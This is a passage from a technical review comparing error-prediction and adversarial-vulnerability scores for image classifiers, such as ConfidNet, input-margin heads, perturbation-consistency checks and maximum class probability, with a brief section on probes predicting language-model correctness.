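Eight steps of PGD probably missed many changes that a stronger attack would have found, so these results are weak evidence against the idea that every image is vulnerable on such a model. With PGD labels, the held-out model's confidence gets a score of 0.694 for attackable CIFAR-10 images, which means that at most 53% of the test images were labelled attackable at 0.03. But 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, which is only slightly larger, reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy in the AGAT experiments to 0.00%. That was a different network, but it is hard to believe that almost half of the wide ResNet's images are safe at nearly the same size.

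So the doubt about the labels is justified, because an image that the detector labels safe on an unseen model is probably not safe from a competent attacker. However, different attacks rank the images similarly by how easy they are to attack, and features from other models help to predict that ranking. The ranking is enough to choose training images or decide how to allocate an attack budget.

A better test would measure the same images with a minimum-norm attack, set the thresholds well below 8/255 and report Kendall's tau as well as F1. Repeating the experiment with adversarially trained models would also be useful, since nobody seems to have tested whether a detector trained on some of them works on another.

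## Heads trained to predict errors

The pseudo-margin head's design comes from ConfidNet, a head that estimates whether a classifier's decision is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained ConfidNet on correct labels instead of attacked images.

### Why maximum class probability is high even for errors

The usual confidence score is the maximum class probability, the softmax probability of the predicted class. With K classes, this score is at least 1/K even when the prediction is wrong, so it is never below 0.5 when there are two classes.

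Training pushes the score higher still. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further by enlarging the logits. This also raises the maximum class probability on test images, including those the network gets wrong. The score could still identify errors if they scored lower than correct decisions, but Corbière and colleagues found that the two groups' scores overlap considerably on a CIFAR-10 network.

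### True class probability and its two bounds

The *true class probability* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. It equals the maximum class probability when the decision is correct and is lower, often much lower, when the decision is wrong. For example, if a network classifies a ship as a car with probability 0.95, the true class probability is at most 0.05.

With K classes, two bounds hold:

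- If the true class probability is above 1/2, the decision is right. All the other classes together have less than 1/2, so none of them can have the highest probability.
- If it is below 1/K, the decision is wrong. If the decision were right, no class would have a higher probability than the correct one, so all K probabilities would be below 1/K and their sum would be below 1. But they must add up to 1.

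Between 1/K and 1/2, the decision can be either. Take two pictures of cats and a classifier with three classes, so that the uncertain range runs from 1/3 to 1/2:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Decision | True class probability | Maximum class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Cat (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second picture | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Dog (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.45 |

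The true class probability can't separate these two decisions, and the maximum class probability ranks the wrong one as more trustworthy. The uncertain range disappears with two classes but runs from 0.001 to 0.5 with 1,000. Corbière and colleagues report that correct and wrong predictions overlap for very few images in practice, probably because overconfident networks seldom give intermediate probabilities.

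This near-perfect separation is a little misleading, because computing the true class probability requires the correct label. A head sees only the features h. If it minimises squared error, its best possible output is the average true class probability of images with those features,

Σ q_k(h) p_k(h), summed over the classes k

where p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k and q_k is the actual share of such images that belong to class k. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, q_k would equal p_k and the sum would be Σ p_k², which one can compute from the softmax outputs without any head. So a head can add information only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong and the features reveal how.

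The target isn't ideal for ranking either. Suppose a two-class network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on images of type M and 0.6 on images of type N, and classifies 80% of M and 85% of N correctly. The head's best outputs are then 0.74 for M and 0.57 for N, so it ranks M as safer, although M has more errors. A head trained on a right-or-wrong label would in principle output 0.80 and 0.85 and rank them correctly, but in practice it did worse, probably in part because there are so few errors to learn from.

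### How ConfidNet learns

1. Train the classifier as usual, then freeze it.
2. For each training image, compute the features at the last layer before the class scores and the true class probability.
3. Train a head on these features as for the pseudo-margin, with five dense layers, a final sigmoid and squared error, but with the true class probability as the target.
4. Copy the *encoder*, the part of the classifier that turns a picture into features. Attach the head to the copy and train both further at a lower learning rate.

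The original classifier still makes all the predictions, so step 4 can't change which ones are wrong. During this step, Corbière and colleagues turn off *dropout*, which randomly disables some units at each training update, because the noise could make the copied encoder drift too far from the original. Fine-tuning with dropout on brought no improvement.

### Results against simpler scores

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with three other scores. Besides the maximum class probability, they tested *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the network many times with random units disabled and measures how spread out the average prediction is. *Trust Score* divides an image's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. The table gives the AUPR with errors as the positives:

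| Dataset and classifier | Maximum class probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), one hidden layer | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.522 | 0.574 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.351 | 0.385 | 0.359 | 0.459 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.482 | 0.439 | 0.433 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.737 |
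| CamVid (road scenes, every pixel classified) | 0.485 | 0.494 | 0.204 | 0.505 |

ConfidNet has the highest AUPR in every row, but the practical gain is modest on the harder datasets. The CIFAR-10 classifier makes 781 errors on 10,000 test images. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct predictions, maximum class probability also accepts 371 of the errors and ConfidNet accepts 351. The AUROC is 0.915 for maximum class probability and 0.921 for both ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout.

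Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the image-classification experiments over five runs. On CIFAR-10 the AUPR was 0.537 for ConfidNet and 0.484 for the maximum class probability, with a spread of less than 0.01 for each, so the improvement is not due to a lucky run. They also measured the *AURC*, the error rate among accepted decisions averaged over every possible share of decisions accepted. On CIFAR-100 it was lower for Monte Carlo dropout (10.1%) than for ConfidNet (10.8%), so their statement that ConfidNet wins in every setting is too strong.

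Much of the head's advantage over the maximum class probability comes from fine-tuning. In the five-run experiments on CIFAR-100, the head on frozen features had an AUPR of 0.713, the same as the maximum class probability. Fine-tuning the copied encoder raised it to 0.736. The whole gain on that dataset therefore came from a second encoder, which doubles the computation, and not from the classifier's own features. In the 2019 results, the head on frozen features scored 0.727, compared with 0.720 for the maximum class probability, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.737.

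The choice of loss also affected the results. These are AUPRs on CIFAR-10, where the maximum class probability scored 0.454:

| What the head learns | AUPR |
|---|---|
| True class probability, squared error | 0.499 |
| True class probability divided by maximum class probability, squared error | 0.488 |
| Right or wrong, cross-entropy loss | 0.480 |
| Right or wrong, focal loss (more weight on hard examples) | 0.478 |
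| Correct decisions ranked above errors | 0.440 |

Corbière and colleagues suggest that the true class probability gives the head finer information than a yes-or-no label. Such a label treats a correct decision with probability 0.55 the same as one with probability 0.999, even though the first is nearly an error and the head can learn what doubtful images look like from it.

The ranking loss did worse than using no head. This is only weak evidence against training a margin head on pairs, because a pair of margins contains much more information than a pair of right-or-wrong labels.

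### The shortage of errors

A good classifier makes few errors on its training images, so a head trained on the same images has few errors to learn from. The CIFAR-100 classifier is 95.56% accurate on its training images and 65.96% accurate on held-out images. If 45,000 images are used for training and 5,000 are held out, it makes about 2,000 training errors and 1,700 held-out errors. The held-out errors should be more like test errors, because the classifier could not have memorised those images.

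Corbière and colleagues tested whether held-out images make better training data for the head:

| Dataset and classifier | Maximum class probability | Head trained on the training set | Head trained on the held-out 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.377 | 0.573 | 0.334 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.351 | 0.439 | 0.342 |
| SVHN | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
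| CIFAR-100 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

On the first three rows, the head trained on held-out images does worse than the maximum class probability. A digit classifier that is 99.1% accurate makes only about 54 errors on 6,000 held-out digits, too few to train five dense layers. On CIFAR-100, held-out training is ahead by 0.002, well within the variation between runs. Holding out more images would supply more errors but leave fewer images to train the classifier. A margin head avoids this problem because every attacked image has a margin to learn from.

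The shortage may also explain poor results on ImageNet. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a copy of a vision transformer to predict the errors of the original, which was 83.9% accurate. The copy had an AUROC of 0.601 when trained on the true class probability, but only 0.516, barely better than chance, when trained on right-or-wrong labels with cross-entropy.

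Luo and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that the predictor trained on the true class probability recognised 0% of errors. This figure is not very informative, because they counted an error as recognised only if the predictor's output fell below 1/K, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. By the same rule, a ConfidNet head recognises 0% of errors on CIFAR-10, even though its AUROC there is 0.921. The low AUROC on ImageNet is better evidence of a problem, since it doesn't depend on a threshold.

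Their remedy is a loss that penalizes missed errors more heavily than doubts about correct decisions. With their settings for the vision transformer, the largest penalty for a missed error is about 8.5 times the largest penalty for doubting a correct decision. The new loss raised the AUROC to 0.737 on ImageNet but only from 0.921 to 0.922 on CIFAR-10. Their main ImageNet comparison leaves out the maximum class probability, so it doesn't show that the improved predictor is worth using.

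### Changing the classifier or the target

In *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, Tsiligkaridis (2020) changed the classifier to make its errors easier to distinguish from correct predictions. A *Dirichlet network* outputs a positive number a_k for each class. These numbers define a distribution over possible probability vectors, and the probability of class k is a_k divided by their sum. The training loss discourages large values for wrong classes. With this loss, most errors on CIFAR-10 have a true class probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A true class probability that low guarantees that the decision is wrong.

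The head learns the true class probability by squared error, with an added penalty when its output for an error is too high or its output for a correct decision is too low. The loss also has a setting that gives errors more weight, but Tsiligkaridis left it at 1 in the experiments, so errors got no extra weight. These are the AUPRs:

| Dataset | Ordinary network, maximum class probability | Ordinary network, head | Dirichlet network, maximum class probability | Dirichlet network, head |
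|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.471 | 0.464 | 0.616 | 0.638 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.520 | 0.716 | 0.615 | 0.743 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | 0.626 | 0.694 | 0.675 | 0.732 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.839 | 0.873 |

The ordinary head improves the AUPR by 0.196 on CIFAR-10, about four times the gain that Corbière and colleagues found, but lowers it slightly on Fashion-MNIST. How much a head helps evidently depends a lot on its classifier.

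Comparing the two kinds of network is harder because they make different numbers of errors, which gives their AUPRs different baselines. The Dirichlet network's head has a higher AUROC on the first two datasets and a slightly lower one on the other two.

A more recent proposal changes the target. Corbière and colleagues had already tried dividing the true class probability by the maximum class probability, which gives exactly 1 for every correct decision. But an error with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 gets 0.96, almost the same as a correct decision. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, add a penalty to the denominator for errors only:

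target = p_true / (p_max + p_true + α) if the decision is wrong, and 1 if it is right

When the network makes an error, p_true is less than p_max and the two sum to at most 1, so p_true is below 1/2. The target is therefore below 1/(2(1 + α)) for any number of classes. In the cat example, the target for the wrong decision is 0.40/0.85 = 0.47 when α is 0 and 0.40/1.85 = 0.22 when α is 1.

This guarantees a gap between the targets but not between a head's outputs, because the head must give the same score to a correct and a wrong decision that have the same features. The new target also loses all distinctions between correct decisions, which may be what made the original target useful. As α grows, the target for every error approaches 0, so the targets become plain right-or-wrong labels.

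Singh and colleagues nevertheless report predicting failures better than with earlier targets on recordings of Indian classical music. Their classifier identifies the raga, the melodic framework of a performance. Rejecting the 8% of predictions with the lowest scores raised the classifier's F1, averaged over ragas, from 0.89 to 0.98.

In their 2020 paper, Corbière and colleagues also used ConfidNet to help adapt a network trained on video-game street scenes to unlabelled photographs of real streets. The network labelled the photographs itself, and a version of ConfidNet chose which pixel labels to keep for further training. The overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes, reached 49.9%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier method. Plain ConfidNet reached only 47.6%, and the improvement to 49.9% came from reading the features at several scales and training the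 head to produce similar confidence maps for both kinds of image.

### Do learned scores beat maximum class probability elsewhere?

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran the broadest test of ConfidNet. They compared it with other confidence scores on six datasets and on several kinds of changed data, such as corrupted images and unfamiliar subclasses. They conclude that no method from the literature beats the maximum class probability across a realistic range of failures. These are their results for convolutional networks on test images like those in training (a lower AURC is better):

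| Dataset | AUROC, maximum class probability | AUROC, ConfidNet | AURC, maximum class probability | AURC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| SVHN | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.49% | 0.48% |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in broad classes) | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.82% | 0.83% |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 0.892 | 0.956 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
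| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.891 | 0.708 | 6.2% | 14.3% |

The verdict is fair as a warning against relying on ConfidNet everywhere, because on iWildCam it more than doubles the average error rate among accepted decisions. But ConfidNet's results are better than the summary suggests. It halves that rate on the tissue slides and improves AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, as Corbière and colleagues reported. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where Jaeger and colleagues say the trained scores fail to generalise, its AUROC is 0.878, compared with 0.865 for the maximum class probability.

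ConfidNet appears to lose on CIFAR-100 because the results come from different classifiers. The 7.0% comes from a classifier with 75.1% accuracy, while ConfidNet's 7.3% comes from one with 73.3% accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues also report an AURC of 7.7% for the maximum class probability on a classifier with 73.3% accuracy, so ConfidNet's result is better at equal accuracy.

Monte Carlo dropout raised the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy to 75.5% and reached an AURC of 6.7%, though it took 50 passes per image in this test. There is a reason to let the accuracy gain count, since someone choosing a complete system cares how many errors get through, regardless of whether the classifier avoids them or the score catches them. But to monitor an existing classifier, one needs the scores compared on the same classifier.

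Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding errors in the baseline can make almost any new score look good. Software usually stores probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds many very confident outputs to exactly 1 and erases their order. On a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC of the maximum class probability from 0.949 to 0.859. Computing the softmax with 64 bits restores it. Without this step, a head may appear to beat the baseline only because the baseline's probabilities were rounded.

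Other evaluations also favour simple scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) finds that no advanced method it tested consistently beats softmax confidence across medical datasets. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many methods for making probabilities more accurate or detecting unfamiliar inputs make failure prediction worse. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh compared single-pass scores on image classifiers with frozen features. The maximum class probability and the margin did best on all but one dataset, where entropy was slightly ahead.

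Shin and Kim (2026) offer an explanation in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Many feature-based scores measure how well an image fits its predicted class compared with the others, which the classifier's probabilities already reflect. In their tests, comparing features with the predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the AUROC of the feature score alone by 5.6 percentage points, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined the score with the maximum class probability.

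Shin and Kim also point out that the maximum class probability responds, to a first approximation, to only one direction of change in a vision transformer's 768 features. This is true of any smooth single-number score, even a good one, so it doesn't show that the other 767 directions contain anything useful. They acknowledge that experiments have to settle whether those directions do.

Their own score removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measures how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the maximum class probability, using one weight tuned on validation images. Across five networks and 385 combinations of network and altered data, the combination did at least as well as the maximum class probability in 382 and only slightly worse in the other three. The gains can also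 be tiny, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC for two versions of one vision transformer. The features contain information about errors that the maximum class probability misses, but there may not be much of it on a strong classifier.

### Predicting whether a language model's answer is right

The same idea works on language models, where researchers usually call the head a *probe*. It takes the model's *hidden states*, the activations inside the network as it processes text, as input and estimates whether the answer will be right. The true class probability has no simple equivalent for free-form answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers therefore usually train the probe on right-or-wrong labels, the kind of target that did worse for ConfidNet.

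*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict a looped model's correctness before the model has answered. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times. The probe reads the hidden states for the question and the first few tokens of the response. On the 412 test responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a probe limited to surface features of the text.

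A probe could achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard questions, which is possible from the text alone. The study checks this with a classifier that uses word counts from the question and the same 48 tokens. This classifier scored 0.641, and the hidden-state probe scored about 0.12 higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). A fine-tuned language model predicted errors from the text better than the word-count classifier did, and the study concludes that hidden states do not outperform every text-based predictor across questions. The interval is wide partly because errors were also scarce here, with only 45 of the 412 responses wrong.

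*What Am I Missing?* (2026) trains probes on Qwen3 models, a family of open-weight language models, as they solve mathematics problems. It reports *Brier scores*, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, of 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Lower is better, but these scores are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. If a model is right 86% of the time, a probe that always outputs 0.86 scores 0.12 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The larger model's lower score may only mean that it makes fewer mistakes.

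An error predictor can also be accurate on average and still miss the errors that matter most. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a small transformer to read the hidden states at each step of a chain of reasoning and predict whether the final answer is right. The probe failed to detect errors on problems beyond the model's ability more often than it failed to detect near misses. Its overall calibration could still look good because wrong answers were a minority of the data.

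None of these figures measures transfer to a different kind of task. A probe that has learned which mathematical topics a model often gets wrong would be of little use on questions about law, whereas a probe that detects some general sign of uncertainty might still work. Training a probe on one subject and testing it on another would help show which kind it is, especially if it were compared with a classifier given only the question. Transfer may be limited even within a single task. For the music classifier, Singh and colleagues restored their head's performance on a second collection of recordings by fine-tuning it on labels for 5% of the new samples.

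## How vulnerability and confidence scores differ

The pseudo-margin head and ConfidNet, the head that predicts errors, take the same kind of features as input. A low pseudo-margin suggests that a small change to the network's input could alter the decision, while a low ConfidNet score suggests that the decision is already wrong. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Four kinds of decision

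XU80, one of the two models with a trained margin head, is 93.69% accurate on CIFAR-10 and has a robust accuracy of 63.89% at 8/255. Its 10,000 test images therefore divide like this:

| | Robust | Vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,389 | 2,980 | 9,369 |
| Wrong | unknown | unknown | 631 |

XU80 correctly classifies many images that an attack can flip. These make up 29.8% of the test set and are nearly five times as numerous as its errors. Clean and robust accuracy don't determine how the 631 errors divide by input margin, because robust accuracy counts every error as a failure regardless of its margin.

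A perfect error detector would flag exactly those 631 images. Even if all of them were vulnerable, it would find only 17% of the vulnerable images. A perfect vulnerability detector would also be a poor error detector, because the model would have classified at least 83% of the flagged images correctly. The proportions vary between models. On HE1, a CIFAR-100 model, 30.8% of decisions are correct but vulnerable and 40.8% are incorrect.

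In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call predictions in the right-but-vulnerable cell "correct-but-fragile" and train language and vision-language models to make fewer of them on questions with a fixed list of answers. They define the margin as the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the others. A negative margin means the model is wrong, and a small positive margin means it is right but close to changing its answer. The margin can measure both correctness and vulnerability because the label is known in training. On a new input, only the predicted class is known, and a margin measured from that class is never negative, so its sign can't show whether the model is right.

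### Why an input margin cannot reveal an error

Calculating an input margin doesn't involve the correct label, so any link between margins and errors must come from where the model's boundary lies relative to the data. Suppose a model places pictures on a line and labels those above 0.50 as cats and those below as dogs. If the correct dividing point is 0.47, the model mislabels only the pictures between 0.47 and 0.50, so all its errors have input margins of at most 0.03.

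A slightly misplaced boundary produces errors with small margins, but a model that has learned a wrong rule can also make errors far from any boundary.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, found that misclassified inputs tend to have smaller margins than correctly classified ones, at least on small networks. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to the input up to a given size alters the network's decision, and searched for the largest size it could prove. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 units, each exact check took 11 seconds, so they mostly used a faster verifier that gives a lower bound on the l-infinity margin. The bound averaged 0.0227 for correctly classified digits and 0.0056 for misclassified ones, over only ten digits of each kind. Plots of 100 digits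 of each kind have the same pattern.

On a larger digit classifier with 98.62% accuracy, rejecting digits with a bound below 0.01 removed 75% of the errors and 3% of the correct decisions. At those rates, the rule would reject about 104 of the 138 errors in 10,000 digits, along with 296 correct decisions. The error rate among accepted digits would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%, but roughly three in four rejected digits would have been classified correctly.

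It is unclear how far this carries over to a model like XU80. Liu and colleagues had to keep their networks simple enough for the verifier, and their CIFAR-10 classifier was only 73.66% accurate. Ngnawé and colleagues measured margins on all 10,000 test images, which could be used to work out how XU80's 631 errors divide, but they don't report that split.

### When confidence and the logit margin rank inputs alike

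Let f₁ be the highest logit, f₂ the second-highest and m = f₁ − f₂ the logit margin. With two classes, the maximum class probability is

p_max = e^f₁ / (e^f₁ + e^f₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This depends only on m and increases with it, so the two scores rank any set of inputs identically. A low value could mean that the decision is likely to be wrong or that it is vulnerable to attack, and comparing the two scores can't show which.

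With more classes, each additional rival adds a term to the denominator:

p_max = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + e^(−(f₁ − f₃)) + …)

The ranking can now differ, as it does for these two pictures:

| Picture | Logits | Logit margin | Maximum class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3.0, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.2 | 62% |
| W | 5.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

Picture V has a larger logit margin than the other picture, but lower confidence because it has two close rival classes instead of one. Counting both rivals makes sense for predicting errors, since either could be the correct class, but an adversarial attack needs to reach only one of them to flip the prediction. If the classes' weight vectors are equidistant, V is farther from the nearest decision boundary in feature space, so its lower confidence wrongly suggests that it is the more vulnerable picture.

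For K classes, a logit margin of m allows any confidence from 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) up to, but not including, 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With ten classes and a margin of 2, confidence can be anywhere from 45% to 88%. Confidence and logit margin can therefore order two inputs differently only if the inputs' margins differ by less than ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 4.6 for 100. This leaves considerable scope for disagreement, because on several CIFAR-10 models the logit margin cut-off that catches 95% of vulnerable inputs is below 2.2.

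Multiplying all logits by a constant can change how inputs rank by confidence but never how they rank by logit margin. If the logits of V and W are multiplied by five, their confidences become 99.5% and 99.3%, so V now ranks above W. Kalita and Singh state that this rescaling leaves the confidence ranking unchanged, which is true only for two classes. The effect was tiny in their tests, where it changed the AUROC for predicting errors on one dataset from 0.950 to 0.951.

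They also found that confidence and the logit margin predict errors about equally well. Across four groups of networks, the two scores' average AUROCs never differed by more than 0.005. It is an open question whether the same holds for predicting vulnerability, because Ngnawé and colleagues report no results for the maximum class probability, though anyone with their data could compute them in minutes.

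### What a flip requires

A natural way to check a model's decision is to make several small, harmless changes to the image and see whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh asked when this check gives information beyond the model's confidence. They start from the inequality behind the Lipschitz bound on the input margin. This inequality relates a change of label to the logit margin and has a short proof.

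Suppose a change to the input adds Δ to the logits and moves the decision from class i to class j. Beforehand, class i led class j by at least the logit margin m. Afterwards, class j is level or ahead:

f_j + Δ_j ≥ f_i + Δ_i

Rearranging gives

m ≤ f_i − f_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_i ≤ |Δ_i| + |Δ_j|

For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between them is (a − b)². Therefore

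m ≤ √2 · √(Δ_i² + Δ_j²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the l2 length of the whole logit displacement. So a flip requires a logit margin of at most √2 times the displacement. No smaller constant would work. If the margin is 1, the leading logit falls by 0.5 and its rival rises by 0.5, the two classes tie. The displacement is then 0.71, and √2 times 0.71 is 1.

The inequality holds for every classifier and every kind of change, including rotations and attacks, and Kalita and Singh also use it to build a statistical guarantee against flips. The model's ordinary output already contains m, so altering the picture can add information for predicting errors only through the displacement, and only if right and wrong decisions with the same logits tend to be displaced differently.

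If the results of a vulnerability check add no information about whether a decision is right once the logits are known, combining them with the logits cannot give a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone. That best score is the true probability that the decision is right, given the logits. The maximum class probability only approximates it, so other scores could still have a higher AUROC than the maximum class probability.

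### Perturbation checks on unaltered images

Kalita and Singh made six copies of each picture: one rotated by two degrees, one brighter, one with more contrast, one with light noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed as a JPEG. Their consistency score averages two numbers, the share of copies that keep the label and one minus the average change in confidence. These are the AUROCs for separating right decisions from wrong ones:

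| Networks | Maximum class probability | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks (CNNs), frozen features | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, frozen features | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-10 networks trained end to end | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures, frozen features | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

The consistency score is worse in every row. For the frozen CNNs, it is worse by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency check takes 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass.

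To check the explanation, they sorted the images into ten groups by logit margin and tested how well the displacement distinguished right from wrong decisions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. The mild changes therefore displace right and wrong decisions on unaltered images by similar amounts, and the logit margin largely determines which decisions flip.

One score that uses altered copies did beat the maximum class probability, raising the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 networks from 0.920 to 0.939. It averages the model's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies. This fits the theory, because averaging can better estimate the probability of being right, whereas counting prediction flips mostly repeats information already in the margin.

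Input margins may still contain extra information about errors. The six changes point in more or less arbitrary directions, while the input margin concerns the worst direction. The light noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers, so its l2 length is about 0.55. It flipped only 6.1% of the frozen CNNs' decisions. In Paiton and colleagues' tests, attacks limited to an l2 length of 0.5 made an ordinary network misclassify all 100 images. The networks differ, but a picture can clearly keep its classification under mild changes and still be vulnerable to attack.

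The grouping test would work equally well for a pseudo-margin, though nobody seems to have tried it. It would involve grouping images by logit margin and checking whether the head's output separates errors within each group.

### Noise and attacks

The theory predicts that perturbation checks help when something has corrupted the model's output so that two images with the same logits respond differently to a further change. Kalita and Singh found two such cases.

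Noisy images are one case where the consistency score finds errors better than the logit margin does. On the four kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher. The networks were overconfident on these images, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring was the most useful single check, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the logit margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a label that changes afterward probably depended on the noise.

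Most of this gain disappears if the type of corruption is new. Adding the check to the model's confidence raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13 when the rule for combining them was learned from labelled images with the same noise. The gain was 0.067 when the training images had other kinds of noise, and 0.002 when they had no noise. Over all 19 corruptions, the consistency score did slightly worse than the maximum class probability.

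The scores also differ on attacked images. At 2/255, the consistency score separated images attacked with PGD from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the maximum class probability. The second figure is below 0.5 because PGD makes the wrong class so probable that attacked images tend to have higher confidence than unaltered ones. Flagging high confidence instead of low would give 0.63 at 2/255 and 0.98 at 8/255, where the consistency score falls to 0.73. The consistency score is still better at 2/255, but by less than the published figures suggest. However, an attacker could easily evade the reversed rule by stopping the attack before the confidence became unusually high.

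Features were more useful than labels here. The distance a picture's features moved under the same six changes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 at all three attack sizes.

These attacks were designed without the check in mind. Kalita and Singh also tried an attacker who wants the new label to stay the same under the six changes. When the attacker strongly favored stability, the attacked images looked safer than unaltered ones, but only 6% to 9% of attacks still changed the decision. They conclude that this attacker can rarely achieve both aims. That conclusion is a little optimistic, because at 8/255 an attacker with a milder preference still changed 86% of decisions and cut the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67.

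All of these results come from networks without adversarial training, whereas margin heads are meant for models with it. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same architectures. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 models were more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained models were less overconfident even on unaltered images, and their confidence could be used to flag errors. But under a type of attack not used in their training, this method of flagging errors worked about as poorly as it did for ordinary models. A perturbation check may well help less on an adversarially trained model, since the model's confidence is already less misleading.

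### Stable errors on shifted data

Many wrong predictions remain wrong when the input changes slightly, especially when the test data differ from the training data. Kalita and Singh found an extreme case in OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans in four classes. In the training data, 47% of the scans are normal and 8% have drusen, which are deposits under the retina, but the test set has equal numbers of each class.

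A ResNet-18 with frozen features was 62.9% accurate on the test scans but kept its label on 91.3% of the altered copies. The two-degree rotation had no effect on such small scans. Under the other five operations, the misclassified scans kept their wrong labels at least 72% of the time, even assuming that every label change affected a misclassified scan. The model correctly labelled only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as any others.

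The class proportions explain part of this. Adding a constant to each class's logit to correct for the different proportions raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%, on average over all the OCTMNIST models. Kalita and Singh also produced stable errors deliberately. When they removed 98% of the birds and cats from CIFAR-10's training images, a model recognised only 9% of the test images in those two classes, but the labels it gave them stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes.

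Many of these errors are probably in the wrong-but-robust cell, although surviving mild changes doesn't prove that an input margin is large. Even a perfect vulnerability score would miss errors in that cell.

Shifted data could also make the score less accurate, because the margin head learned to estimate margins from a few thousand training images. Ngnawé and colleagues tested their scores only on images from the same distribution and left other inputs to future work. One could start by attacking a few hundred CIFAR-10-C images and measuring tau separately for each corruption.

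### Whether adversarial examples look vulnerable

Suppose an attacker changes a picture x by at most ε to get x′, which the network labels differently. Because x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, the input margin of x′ is at most ε, however far past the boundary the attacker has pushed it. An exact margin check with a threshold of ε would therefore flag every adversarial example made with a change of at most ε.

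Margin estimates have no such guarantee. They work best on the examples that minimum-norm attacks produce. These examples lie almost exactly on the boundary, so their logit margins are tiny. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the 99th percentile of these logit margins with the cut-off below which an input is flagged as vulnerable. On MD0, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, the percentile was 0.06 and the cut-off was 11.04. Among the CIFAR-10 models listed, the two values were closest on CU80, at 1.32 and 2.02. At least 99% of the altered images would therefore be flagged on every model in the comparison, which did not include DI0 or XU80.

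An attack that continues after the label changes is much harder to catch. For example, PGD images had high confidence in Kalita and Singh's tests, so a score that treats high confidence as safe would rank many of them as safer than ordinary pictures.

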